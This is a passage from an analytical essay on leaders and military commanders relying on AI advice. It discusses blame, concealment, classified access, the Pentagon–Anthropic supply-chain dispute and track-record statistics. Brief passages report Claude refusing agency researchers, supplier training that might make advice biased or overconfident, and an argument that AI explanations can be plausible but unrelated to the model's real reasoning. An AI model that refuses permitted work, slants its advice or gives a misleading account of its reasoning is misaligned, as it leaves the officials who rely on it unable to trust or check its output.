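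A judge deciding on probation is a weak stand-in for a prime minister deciding on war. The judge handles many similar cases, and courts already used algorithms to advise on such decisions when Ozer and colleagues ran their surveys. They also collected at least two of their three samples before ChatGPT was released.

Opinion polls seem much more hostile to AI, but they are mostly about letting it make decisions rather than taking its advice. In a Morning Consult survey of 1,976 US adults, published as ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), 79% said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. A president who asked a chatbot for advice and then gave the order herself would meet that condition. *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?* reports a similar distinction in Britain and Japan, where people were open to members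 of parliament using AI as a tool but strongly opposed to handing decisions over to it.

*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) found that 49% of its 3,594 respondents wanted their government to use less AI and 19% wanted more. Respondents also tended to agree that anonymous forces beyond their control made the decisions affecting their lives, averaging 5.1 on a scale from 1 to 7. An opponent who accused a minister of taking orders from a machine would appeal to a grievance many voters already have. However, the study's scenarios concerned tax, welfare and bail, where an algorithm's output may settle a citizen's case directly.

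These attitudes may change, but perhaps not through familiarity with AI alone. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 workers got tasks from either a human manager or an "AI boss". Weeks later, the experience had barely changed their views on AI in government decisions. Factual information about the technology changed people's views much more. If that applies to AI advisors, a published record of good advice might do more than years of private chatbot use by voters to reduce the blame leaders face for following one.

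### Whether leaders choose what is easiest to defend

Officials sometimes put their own protection first. For *C.Y.A.* (2019), Florian Artinger, Sabrina Artinger and Gerd Gigerenzer surveyed about 950 managers in a public administration about defensive decisions, in which a manager passes over the option she thinks best for the organisation for one that would protect her better if things went wrong. On average, the managers said about a quarter of their most important recent decisions were defensive. That is enough to slow the spread of AI advice, but the managers still chose what they thought best in about three-quarters of those decisions. Because they were reporting on themselves, the true defensive share may be higher.

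Accountability can also make people think harder. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, reviewed the experiments. People thought more self-critically when they learned, before forming an opinion, that they would have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they did not know and who cared about both accuracy and how they reached the decision. When people knew what the audience wanted, they tended to move toward it. When they had already committed themselves, they looked for arguments to defend what they had done.

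A minister who faces a parliament that openly despises chatbots therefore has a reason to avoid them. If she expects an expert inquiry into how she reached her decision, she might consult an AI system to find the weaknesses in her plan. If she consults it only after announcing the decision, she will probably ask for arguments in her favour. She is accountable in all three cases, but accountability is likely to improve her decision only in the second.

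Leaders also act on the blame they expect, which may differ from the blame that surveys measure. In a study of Kentucky bail decisions that Ozer and colleagues cite, the economist Alex Albright found that judges became about 50% more likely to be lenient in marginal cases when an algorithm recommended leniency. Ozer's surveys suggest that the public would not shift blame in the way the judges expected, but Albright attributes the change to the judges' belief that some of the blame for a mistake would fall on the recommendation.

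### Who takes the blame when a machine is wrong

The blame for an AI's mistake may also fall on someone other than the leader. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that when automated systems fail, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over what happened. The title compares the operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. One of the paper's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open but an indicator light led the operators to think it was closed. Official accounts still put much of the blame on the operators.

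If Elish is right that blame falls on the human nearest the system, accountability deters some people more than others. An officer who approves an AI's recommendation has good reason to fear blame. The head of government who wanted the system may be too far removed to be blamed, and can then demand AI advice at little personal risk. But in a small decision-making group, the nearest human is the leader, and a foreign minister who consults a chatbot alone has nobody else to take the blame.

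Müller and colleagues describe another overlooked group, the "integrators", who are the staff who fit an AI system into a government's existing procedures. When such a system fails, people usually blame its developers for a design fault or its users for misusing it. But integrators have to make sure that developers know what leaders need and that leaders understand the system's output, since few developers have studied war and few ministers have technical training.

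Integrators also have much less power than the people they serve. A minister can overrule them, or dismiss them if they are outside consultants. Müller and colleagues warn that this can keep integrators silent about risks. Suppose an integrator knows that an AI advisor has always judged civil wars poorly. He risks his job by saying so just as the minister is looking for support for her plan, and if he keeps quiet, nobody may ever trace the resulting mistake to him.

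To reduce that risk, Müller and colleagues recommend better training and higher standing for integrators, clear rules of accountability, and structured discussions between integrators and senior users. They do not test these measures. They note that a system for deciding on war has only a handful of powerful users at a time, who change with each government, so integrators can't run the large trials that would show which users misread the output.

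### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, a Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. At least 168 people died, according to UN and Iranian officials. US investigators concluded that American forces had probably fired the missile. In September, witnesses at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, discussed who is accountable when AI contributes to such a strike.

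Nobody has established publicly whether AI had any part in choosing the school as a target. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether it had used the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform built by Palantir. According to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026), the Pentagon had still not released its findings by the time of the hearing. The main claims are:

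- Sources briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that the coordinates came from outdated intelligence that did not show the school, as Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) recounts.
- Former military officials and unnamed sources blamed human analysts, according to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.
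- Several sources said that AI tools, including Claude, had flagged potential targets elsewhere in the war, according to Lyngaas (2026), in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. This is hard to reconcile with Emil Michael's statement that people drew up the target lists without AI.

Even if AI did suggest the school, that would be advice on how to carry out a war, not on whether to start one. The case still shows how accountability works when AI advice is part of a fast routine. Pete Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions", and US law makes commanders responsible for strikes. But Lyngaas reports that the law puts no explicit limit on where AI can be used in the process. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the hearing that a person's approval does not prove they were in control, because they may lack the time, information or authority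 to challenge a recommendation.

Formal responsibility therefore does not seem to have deterred the US military from using AI in targeting. The blame model may explain why. The Pentagon must report civilian casualties to Congress every year, but the law does not require it to say whether AI contributed. If outsiders can't tell which mistakes came from AI advice, a commander can expect the same blame for following bad advice as for making his own mistake. He then has no reason to avoid AI if he thinks it is at least as accurate as his staff, and its speed gives him a reason to prefer it.

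Maven may also make decisions easier to defend. Military Times reports that Maven uses Claude to rank targets and to draft a legal justification for each strike. If so, a commander can get both a recommendation and a justification for it from the same system. The commander could show the justification to an inquiry, but it would be poor evidence that anyone had checked the target independently.

Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed that the casualty reports include AI's role. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace wanted the Pentagon to review whether AI-assisted systems had identified targets correctly. Both proposals would make it possible to blame a commander for following bad advice and to show that he was right to follow good advice. But they may be hard to carry out. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, warned at the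 hearing that it can be difficult to reconstruct how a complex system produced a recommendation.

### When ignoring AI becomes the mistake

The Minab case also contains an early sign of how leaders could come to be blamed more for not using AI than for using it. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because a closer look at satellite images or an internet search could have revealed the school. This is speculation, since nobody is known to have used an AI system for that purpose. But if enough people come to believe it, the next commander who hits a school will have to explain why he did not ask an AI system to check the target.

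Some professionals already feel pressure to follow AI advice. Ozer and colleagues mention a school therapist who said he would be unlikely to go against an AI system's assessment that a student might be suicidal, because he could be held liable. He may know the student well and have good reasons to disagree. But if he rejects the warning and is wrong, there is a written record of it, and few people will ask how often the system gives false alarms.

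A leader could also avoid a written warning by never asking the AI. Suppose the foreign minister would get 8 points of blame for a mistake if she followed the AI, 10 if she overruled it and 5 if she never consulted it. With the same error rates of 20% for the AI and 30% for her own judgment, she would get an average of 1.6 points for following the AI, 3 for overruling it and 1.5 for not asking. An AI company executive deciding whether to release a model could be in a similar position, since her company's model might advise against the release and its answer might come out in a lawsuit.

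Staying ignorant is no longer safe once people expect leaders to consult AI. If the minister also loses 10 points for never asking, she consults the system and follows it. This expectation could form quickly, for example if an inquiry into a disaster criticised a minister for not asking. It could also form before anyone has good evidence that the advice is accurate, since a practice can become normal when a department orders it or rivals adopt it.

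### Disclosed and concealed reliance

Governments that try to keep people accountable for AI-assisted work have mostly made rules about documents. In April 2026, The Irish Times reported how Irish ministers had answered parliamentary questions about AI from Ged Nash of the Labour Party. Many departments do not let staff use AI to generate official documents such as speeches, memos for the government and answers to parliament, but the rules vary:

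- The agriculture department does not permit AI for policy documents, speeches or other official documents.
- The transport department allows AI first drafts of some documents, but not of answers to parliamentary questions.
- The enterprise department allows first drafts, research and "supporting decision making", but holds staff "100 per cent responsible" for the result.
- The children's department requires staff to disclose when they have used AI to generate content.

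These rules make sure a person answers for the text, but they do much less to control advice. An official at the children's department could ask a chatbot which of two policies to recommend, accept its answer and write the memo herself. The AI would have generated none of the content, so on a literal reading she would have nothing to disclose. At the enterprise department, taking the advice would be an approved use, though staff there must be open about any significant use of generative AI.

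Reliance on AI advice is disclosed if the people who judge a decision know that the advice changed it, and concealed if they don't. Leaders may prefer to conceal it because they can be criticised for using AI even when it does no harm. The Swedish prime minister, for example, was criticised for using a chatbot, and a dispute in Britain in November 2026 involved something much more minor than a prime minister asking for advice.

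A train passenger photographed an aide to Prime Minister Andy Burnham using ChatGPT on a speech for the Welsh Labour conference. According to The Straits Times' *PM's speeches are mostly all his own work, says UK government*, the aide asked how to make the draft more "emotive". The Journal's *Burnham writes 'most' of his speeches, Downing Street says* reports that ChatGPT rated one passage about miners more highly because it moved from the miners to their families and the wider community. Downing Street replied that the aide had only sought feedback on a finished draft and that Burnham wrote most of his own speeches. The Press Association reported that none of ChatGPT's suggestions appeared in the speech.

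Nobody claimed that the speech contained an error. The Greek news site iefimerida reports that Lee Anderson, the chairman of the rival party Reform UK, said the episode exposed the hypocrisy of Burnham's public image. So disclosure brought Burnham ridicule for using AI at all, which the blame model leaves out because it covers only mistakes. But people expect a politician's speech to be in his own words, and they may object less to a minister who asks a chatbot to look for flaws in an evacuation plan.

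The model can show why a leader might hide her reliance. Return to the case where people find AI advice strange, so that a mistake costs the minister 10 points of blame if she openly followed the AI and 5 if the decision seems to be her own. If she follows it secretly, a mistake also costs 5, unless someone finds out, in which case it costs 20. With a 10% chance of exposure:

| What she does | Expected blame |
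|---|---|
| Follows the AI openly | 0.2 × 10 = 2.0 |
| Decides for herself | 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 |
| Follows the AI secretly | 0.2 × (0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 20) = 1.3 |

Concealment is her safest choice until the chance of exposure reaches about 17%. Above that, she does better to ignore the AI.

A rule requiring a minister to disclose AI advice would change her behaviour only if someone could enforce it. The chance of exposure might be high on an official system that records every conversation, but it is probably much lower if she uses a chatbot on her own phone. Under such a rule, an honest minister who dislikes ridicule would stop using AI, and a less honest one would switch to her phone. Public statistics would show less reliance in both cases. This is an inference from leaders' incentives, not a measured effect. Some officials may welcome a disclosure rule because it would let them tell critics that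 they followed the procedure.

Disclosing her use of AI advice should deter a minister less if the record is confidential and only a later inquiry can open it. Opponents could not mock her for each consultation, and the inquiry could compare the advice with her reasons for each decision. But if she expects the inquiry to punish her for every warning she overruled, she may still avoid asking the AI.

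## How secrecy and dependence on suppliers restrict AI advice

A leader who is willing to take AI advice, and to take responsibility for it, may still be unable to ask her most important questions. Because of secrecy, the AI may lack the facts that decide the question, the leader may fear that her questions will reveal her plans, and outsiders can't check how good the advice was. The leader also depends on the company that supplies the model. In 2026, a contract dispute led the US government to ban Anthropic's models from military work, although the disputed uses had nothing to do with advice.

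### When the advisor lacks the deciding fact

Suppose the foreign minister asks a public chatbot whether rebels will take the capital within a month. From news reports and the history of similar wars, it puts the chance at 20%. She would withdraw her staff at 60%, so they stay. But her intelligence service has intercepted a message in which the commander of the garrison offers to surrender the city. Say such a message is 12 times as likely to appear if the city is about to fall as if it is not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, then gives:

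revised odds = (0.2 / 0.8) × 12 = 3

Odds of 3 to 1 are a probability of 75%. The chatbot's reasoning was sound, and 20% was a sensible forecast from public information. The advice was still bad, because a single message it did not have was enough to raise the forecast above her threshold.

The minister could do this calculation herself, but it is easy to get wrong. If the message is only three times as likely when the city is about to fall as when it is not, the probability is 43% and her staff should stay. If newspapers have reported that the garrison's officers are sending their families abroad, the chatbot's forecast may already reflect the same plot, in which case she would count it twice.

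A chatbot with a record of well-calibrated forecasts for the public could still be too optimistic when a minister asks whether a capital will fall. She asks mostly when secret reports have alarmed her, and in those cases the capital falls more often than public facts suggest.

### What classification allows a model to use

Whether an AI advisor can receive the intercepted message depends on where the advisor runs. US officials classify secrets as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to the harm that disclosure could do, and they keep the more sensitive ones on separate networks. They also put some secrets in compartments, which even people with a Top Secret clearance may read only if they have a specific need.

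Below these levels is controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret, such as the home addresses of embassy staff. The Pentagon grades cloud systems by numbered Impact Levels. ChatGPT on GenAI.mil is approved for controlled unclassified information at Impact Level 5, according to *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (Oliverio, 2026). Secret material requires Level 6, so an officer can ask this ChatGPT about the addresses but not about the intercepted message.

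Some models run on classified systems. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon has had a national security version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. Anthropic also obtained a Top Secret clearance for its facilities after 18 months of vetting. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, citing Al Jazeera, reports that the military had used Claude in classified systems. This shows a higher level of access than GenAI.mil offers, but not which secrets the model could draw on, since a clearance makes a company eligible for secret work without giving its model access to any particular file.

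Compartments are harder to handle, because people who share an advisor may not all be allowed to see the same facts. If a cabinet committee uses one system, its operators can limit it to material that every member may read, which could leave out the intercepted message. Or they can base each member's answers on what that member may read. The system might then advise the minister to withdraw and her deputy to stay, and the deputy could guess from the difference that there is a secret. In either case, engineers would do better to keep the secret documents outside the model and supply only the permitted ones with each question, because a model trained on the documents might repeat them to the wrong person.

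### Questions that reveal intentions

A question can reveal a secret plan even if it contains no secret facts. If a minister asks a public chatbot how to get 40 people out of a particular capital at night, anyone who reads the question learns that she is considering an evacuation. Those readers could include the supplier's staff, hackers or a foreign intelligence service. If that country's government found out, it might take the question as a sign that its allies expect it to fall. The minister could ask about ten capitals to hide the one she means, but her follow-up questions would probably reveal it.

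A secure system reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't read the scores. But somebody in the government still runs the servers, so a president who was thinking of dismissing the head of an intelligence agency would be unwise to discuss it with a chatbot that the agency operates.

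Leaders may therefore be willing to give an official system military secrets but not political ones. A human confidant can also leak, but he does not keep a searchable transcript of everything the leader has asked. This reluctance could slow political leaders' reliance on AI even after their governments have solved the technical problems.

### Records that outsiders cannot check

An advisor's track record is less persuasive when outsiders can't see the questions. Suppose a ministry announces that its AI advisor has an average Brier score of 0.1 on 100 secret forecasts. If only five of the 100 events happened, someone who knew nothing about any of them and answered 5% every time would have done slightly better, scoring 0.095. Outsiders also can't tell whether officials left out the worst failures.

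A parliamentary committee with security clearances could inspect the record, which would help a new minister decide whether to trust the system. The inspection would do less for the minister's standing with voters, who would have to trust the committee. Secrecy therefore weakens Carl Shulman's argument that leaders could cite a trusted advisor to deflect blame, at least for decisions that depend on secret intelligence.

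### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A minister who is satisfied with a model's reasoning must also trust the company behind it. The company may have trained the model to favour certain answers, deliberately or by accident. It can also withdraw the model or replace it with one that gives different advice. The Pentagon raised all these fears about Anthropic.

Relations between the Pentagon and Anthropic were good until late 2025. That July, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military use allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines kill without human control. When the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most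 of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth told him that the Pentagon had other suppliers, who would never have a veto over it. He gave Anthropic three days to drop its restrictions on these uses. If it refused, he would either treat Claude as a danger to national security and exclude Anthropic from defence work as a "supply chain risk", or treat Claude as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply it without the restrictions.

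Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth said that no military contractor could do any business with the company. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, who had written the memo justifying the designation, emailed Amodei about a new draft contract, saying "we are very close here".

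Michael's memo claimed that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. It also claimed that Anthropic wanted to approve operational decisions. Michael later explained that he meant an offer Anthropic had made in December to consider exceptions to its restrictions if the Pentagon telephoned at the time. Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two laws:

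| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September 2026) |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the supplier need to intend harm? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
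| Effect | An injunction blocks the designation | The designation remains in force |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. She also found that the Pentagon's copy of Claude does not change once delivered, and that Anthropic can't access it, alter it or shut it down. Anthropic can change its behaviour only by supplying a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

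The majority of the appeals court in Washington thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model, because its training methods could constrain military operations even if the company could not change the model afterwards, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The Pentagon said that a similar refusal during an operation could cost lives. Judge Lin had given that kind of incident little weight, because the agency involved, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic had helped to fix the problem. The dissenting appeals judge would have required malicious intent under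 the second law as well.

Lawyers disagree about how broadly the ruling should apply. Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) objects that the same reasoning could apply to a logistics contractor that refuses to send its staff into a war zone without protection.

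The case was still open in early December. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, argues that the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk and that the Pentagon did not use Claude for "war activities" (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*).

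### What the dispute means for AI advice

Neither of the disputed restrictions would have stopped a commander from asking Claude whether to attack, but his own government took Claude away anyway. An AI advisor can therefore become unavailable for reasons unrelated to the quality of its advice, and any record of that advice then loses most of its value.

Suppose a ministry has a 20% chance each year of losing its supplier and needs eighteen months to build a useful record. It has a 72% chance (0.8^1.5) of finishing the record in time. If it builds records for two suppliers at once, and the risks are independent, the chance of finishing at least one rises to 92% (1 − 0.28²). But they may not be independent, because different suppliers can object to the same demand. OpenAI's Pentagon contracts also prohibit mass domestic surveillance and the direction of autonomous weapons, according to Broadband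 Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

A ministry could keep a copy of a model on its own servers. Judge Lin's findings suggest that the supplier would then have no technical way to switch it off, though the contract might still require the ministry to stop using it. But the copy would soon fall behind the models available to rivals.

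It is reasonable to fear that a supplier's training could affect how an AI advisor behaves. If the model refuses a request, the minister at least knows that she needs to ask someone else. If training has made it slightly too confident about air strikes or too favourable to its maker, she may never notice, and tests before deployment may miss it too. This is a reason to test every supplier's models, and as Judge Lin pointed out, the concern is not specific to Anthropic's.

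### The Army's attempt to build its own chatbot

The US Army's prototype chatbot, VictorBot, looks like a way to avoid depending on suppliers. It is part of Victor, a system in which soldiers post questions and lessons from the field on an internal forum. VictorBot combines the posts into an answer and cites the ones it used. IBTimes UK's *US Army Builds First AI Chatbot for Troops*, which relays WIRED's interview with the Army's technology chief, Alex Miller, says the system uses more than 500 collections of data, including classified material from Ukraine and Iran.

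The Army seems to own the data and the forum, but it depends on a supplier for the part of VictorBot that produces the answers. The article describes the tool as built and controlled "entirely in-house", yet it also reports Miller saying that an outside company, which he would not name, runs and fine-tunes the underlying models. Fine-tuning adjusts a model that has already been trained, and Miller did not say who trained the original. It could be a commercial model or one that anyone can download.

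VictorBot is also far from being a strategic advisor. Miller's example of a question for it was how to set up electronic warfare equipment for a mission, which an experienced specialist could answer. Lauren Kahn, who co-wrote the aircraft identification study, told WIRED that its clearest near-term value was in administration and logistics. She also thought the Army might eventually bring in a major AI company, because they have the advantage in building models.

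Owning the data does make it easier for the Army to change suppliers. If the Army owns the documents, past questions and scores, it can test a new model on them in a few days and compare the answers. This is probably a more realistic goal for most governments than training a powerful model of their own.

### Executives who own the model

AI company executives avoid most of these problems. They can run their own model on their own servers and give it the company's secrets without applying for a clearance or signing a contract. They can also use it before anyone else.

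Insiders at an AI company can use a new model before governments can, as happened with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had the model internally before it briefed senior officials, so Amodei could have asked it for advice before Hegseth could. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a restricted release for defensive cybersecurity, and it later gave government partners access. By mid-April, according to news reports cited in Judge Lin's ruling, NASA and the National Security Agency had begun to deploy the model, even though the President had ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

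The lead may be small, however. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every four months, insiders who get a model three months early can use it for tasks 1.7 times as long as other users' models can handle. Compared with a government that is a year behind, they could handle tasks eight times as long. Mythos also stood out for finding flaws in software, which does not show that it gives better strategic advice than the models governments already had.

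Executives still face some limits:

- Company safety rules may delay their use of a new model. Anthropic has a 14-day ban on using newly trained models to speed up further development, according to InfoCity's *Anthropic поставил на паузу обучение новой модели Claude* (2026), though this is a secondhand account. Such a ban might stop an executive from asking which research project to fund, but not whether to buy another company.
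- They lack other people's secrets. A model that knows everything about Anthropic's plans still has to guess when OpenAI will release its next model or what the Pentagon will do.
- Their questions may become evidence. Anthropic became a publicly traded company in November 2026, so shareholders who sue it could ask a court for transcripts of what its executives asked Claude.
- The model may be biased toward the company that trained it, and it is an awkward source of advice on whether to release the model itself.

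None of these limits would stop an executive who wanted AI advice from getting it within weeks. Secrecy may delay political leaders and military planners by years, but it is a weak reason for an AI company to adopt AI advice slowly.

### How much advice needs secrets

However, secure systems already exist, and many strategic questions don't depend on secret facts. Whether to join a trade agreement or how to regulate AI companies depends mostly on public information. Even in intelligence work, the volunteers in the forecasting tournament beat the agencies' classified prediction market without seeing any secrets. Their result shows that a good advisor with public information can beat a mediocre one with access to secrets. It doesn't show that secrets are useless, because the volunteers also had a better method, and secret information might have improved their forecasts further.

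A leader can also reduce the problem by asking the chatbot which facts would reverse its advice. If the minister asks this about withdrawing and the list includes a surrender by the garrison, she can check the list against her intelligence reports and work out whether the advice still holds, without typing in a secret. This would help most with decisions that unfold over months, when she has time to go through the list with her analysts. It would help less in a crisis, when the deciding secret may be one that neither she nor the chatbot would list.

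## How an AI advisor could earn trust that is warranted

A leader who can't judge an AI advisor's answers can base her trust on four other things: its track record, the reasons it gives, her staff's opinion of it, and tests by outsiders. Her trust is warranted only if it would fall when the advisor got worse, and any of the four can hide a decline as well as reveal one. The time they take also varies widely, since a minister can read an explanation in five minutes but might have to wait longer than her career for a track record to build up.

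### How long a track record takes

Suppose a foreign ministry asks its AI advisor and its own analysts the same yes/no questions, such as whether an airport will close within a month. The AI's Brier score is better by 0.05 on average, but the difference varies from question to question, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 0.30. The analysts will therefore do better on many single questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for comparing two AI models that works equally well here:

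questions needed = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 / 0.05)² ≈ 283

The 1.96 limits false alarms. If the AI and the analysts were equally good, the ministry would wrongly conclude that one was better only 5% of the time. The 0.84 gives the ministry an 80% chance of detecting the AI's lead if it is real. How long this takes depends on how many questions the ministry can ask:

| AI's average lead | Questions needed | At 20 questions a year | At 50 questions a month |
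|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 71 | 3.5 years | 6 weeks |
| 0.05 | 283 | 14 years | Under 6 months |
| 0.034 | About 610 | 31 years | 1 year |

The last row uses the gap that Kučinskas and colleagues reported between superforecasters and the best AI systems. A lead of 0.05 is large by comparison. If every event had an even chance of happening and the analysts were always 16 percentage points off, an AI that always gave the true probability would lead by only 2 × 0.16², or 0.051.

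Luck can therefore hide a large difference in skill. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) considers two people whose forecasts typically differ by 10 percentage points. Over 100 questions, their average scores must differ by more than 0.04 to show that one is more skilful. But a perfect forecaster would lead a rival who was always 10 points off by only 0.02 on average, so 100 questions would usually be too few to identify the better forecaster.

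A minister doesn't have to meet a scientist's standard of proof, though. She has to listen to someone, and she could favour whichever adviser is ahead. If the AI's true lead is 0.05, it will be ahead about 77% of the time after 20 questions and about 88% of the time after 50. That may be good enough for choosing which embassy reports to read first, but it is a weak basis for going to war.

Scoring the answers takes little work. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that people with AI assistance took a median of about 6–12 minutes to determine a question's outcome, though some questions took up to 55 minutes. At the median pace, one person would need a week or two to score 283 questions, and the ministry would spend the rest of the time waiting for the events to happen.

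### Why 283 questions may not be enough

The calculation assumes that the questions are independent, but a dozen questions about the same civil war are not, because one unexpected event can decide them all. Miller measured this effect on two standard tests of AI models. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, the true uncertainty was about three times what the simple calculation gave. On a test that repeats the same maths problems in different languages, it was 1.9 times as large as the simple calculation gave.

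The number of questions needed grows with the square of that factor. If a ministry's questions are as closely related as the translated maths problems, it needs about 1,000, which takes 20 months at 50 a month. If they are as closely related as the reading questions, it needs about 2,600, which takes more than four years.

A record also favours questions with quick answers. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* lists timely resolution among the qualities its questions should have, and a ministry in a hurry would choose questions the same way. An AI that is good at predicting next month's airport closures may be poor at judging whether an alliance will hold for ten years. The average can also hide differences between subjects. If the AI leads by 0.10 on 200 questions about trade and trails by 0.07 on 83 questions about war, its average lead is still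 0.05, and a minister would be mistaken to trust it on war because of that average.

By the time a model's record is complete, the supplier may have replaced the model. The ministry can test the new model on archived questions, much as *FutureSim* (2026) replays past events to evaluate AI agents. But the test is fair only for events after the new model's training data ends, because its training data may include the answers to earlier questions. If the data ends six months ago, a ministry that asks 50 questions a month has 300 to use, while one that asks 20 a year has 10.

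### How a good record can mislead

A forecaster can improve her score by choosing easy questions. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) had to correct for this because users of the forecasting site GJ Open choose what to forecast. MacKay goes further and says there is no fair way to compare scores from different sets of events. A supplier's claim that its model scored 0.1 elsewhere therefore means little to a ministry until the ministry's own analysts have answered the same questions.

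Rewards can distort forecasts. MacKay's mathematics department holds prediction tournaments for football, and he was leading one with a few games to go. To avoid losing, he replaced the probabilities he had calculated with more cautious ones. He points out that people in second or third place have an incentive to make their forecasts more extreme and hope to get lucky. If a ministry renews only the top-scoring supplier's contract, the supplier in second place could gain by making its model overconfident. Payment in proportion to the score would remove that incentive.

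The more systems a ministry tests, the more likely it is that one will look better than its analysts by luck. Suppose it tests ten models that are all exactly as good as the analysts. Each has a 2.5% chance of looking better by the standard above. If the results are independent, there is a 22% chance that at least one will, and the ministry would probably buy that one. It should test that model again on new questions before anyone relies on it.

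### Blaming the wrong advisor

A leader who doesn't score her advisors' advice may draw the wrong conclusion from a failure, especially if she has several advisors and the result comes late. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) studied this with a naval game. Each player had five aircraft to defend one carrier and attack another. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, a system called DefenseAI recommended how many aircraft to use in defence, and another called OffenseAI recommended how many to use in attack. Every choice affected the later ones, so players could not easily tell which had made them lose.

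Scores depended mainly on the timing of the defence and less on the timing of the attack. Players did best when they sent defenders late and a few at a time, but DefenseAI tended to recommend sending them immediately and together. After bad games, players who kept the same defensive strategy often switched from attacking early, as OffenseAI advised, to attacking late. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players misplaced the blame.

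However, the researchers inferred the blame from how people played. They had asked players how much they trusted each system but did not analyse the answers. A player may have delayed his attack to keep aircraft in reserve for defence, rather than because he blamed OffenseAI. The "best" strategy was only the one that had scored best in these games, and all 26 players were video gamers under 40.

The experiment is therefore weak evidence about ministers, but a minister would find it harder than the players did to judge which system gives better advice. She might take advice about sanctions from one system and about troop deployments from another, and see the result three years later. If war breaks out, she could easily drop the better system. Scoring each system's forecasts separately would make that mistake less likely.

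### Strategies that a commander can't understand

A leader might hope to avoid the wait for a track record by judging the AI's reasons. Hill and Blair (2025), in *Alien Oracles*, argue that this will fail for the most valuable advice. Hill holds a chair at the US Army War College, and Blair is an officer at US Army Cyber Command. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Advanced AI systems can find patterns in more data than any staff could read, and can practise against themselves without copying human habits. They will find strategies that people miss.
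2. The more original a strategy is, the harder it is for a commander to understand. When the Go program AlphaGo played its famous Move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol, experts at first took it for a mistake.
3. An AI can offer a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. Hill and Blair compare this to telling a child that Santa Claus brought the presents.
4. Commanders in a fast war will not have time to tell a true explanation from a false one.
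5. A commander who rejects whatever she doesn't understand may lose to an enemy who acts on such advice.
6. Commanders should therefore base their trust on checks of the AI's output and give up on full explanations.

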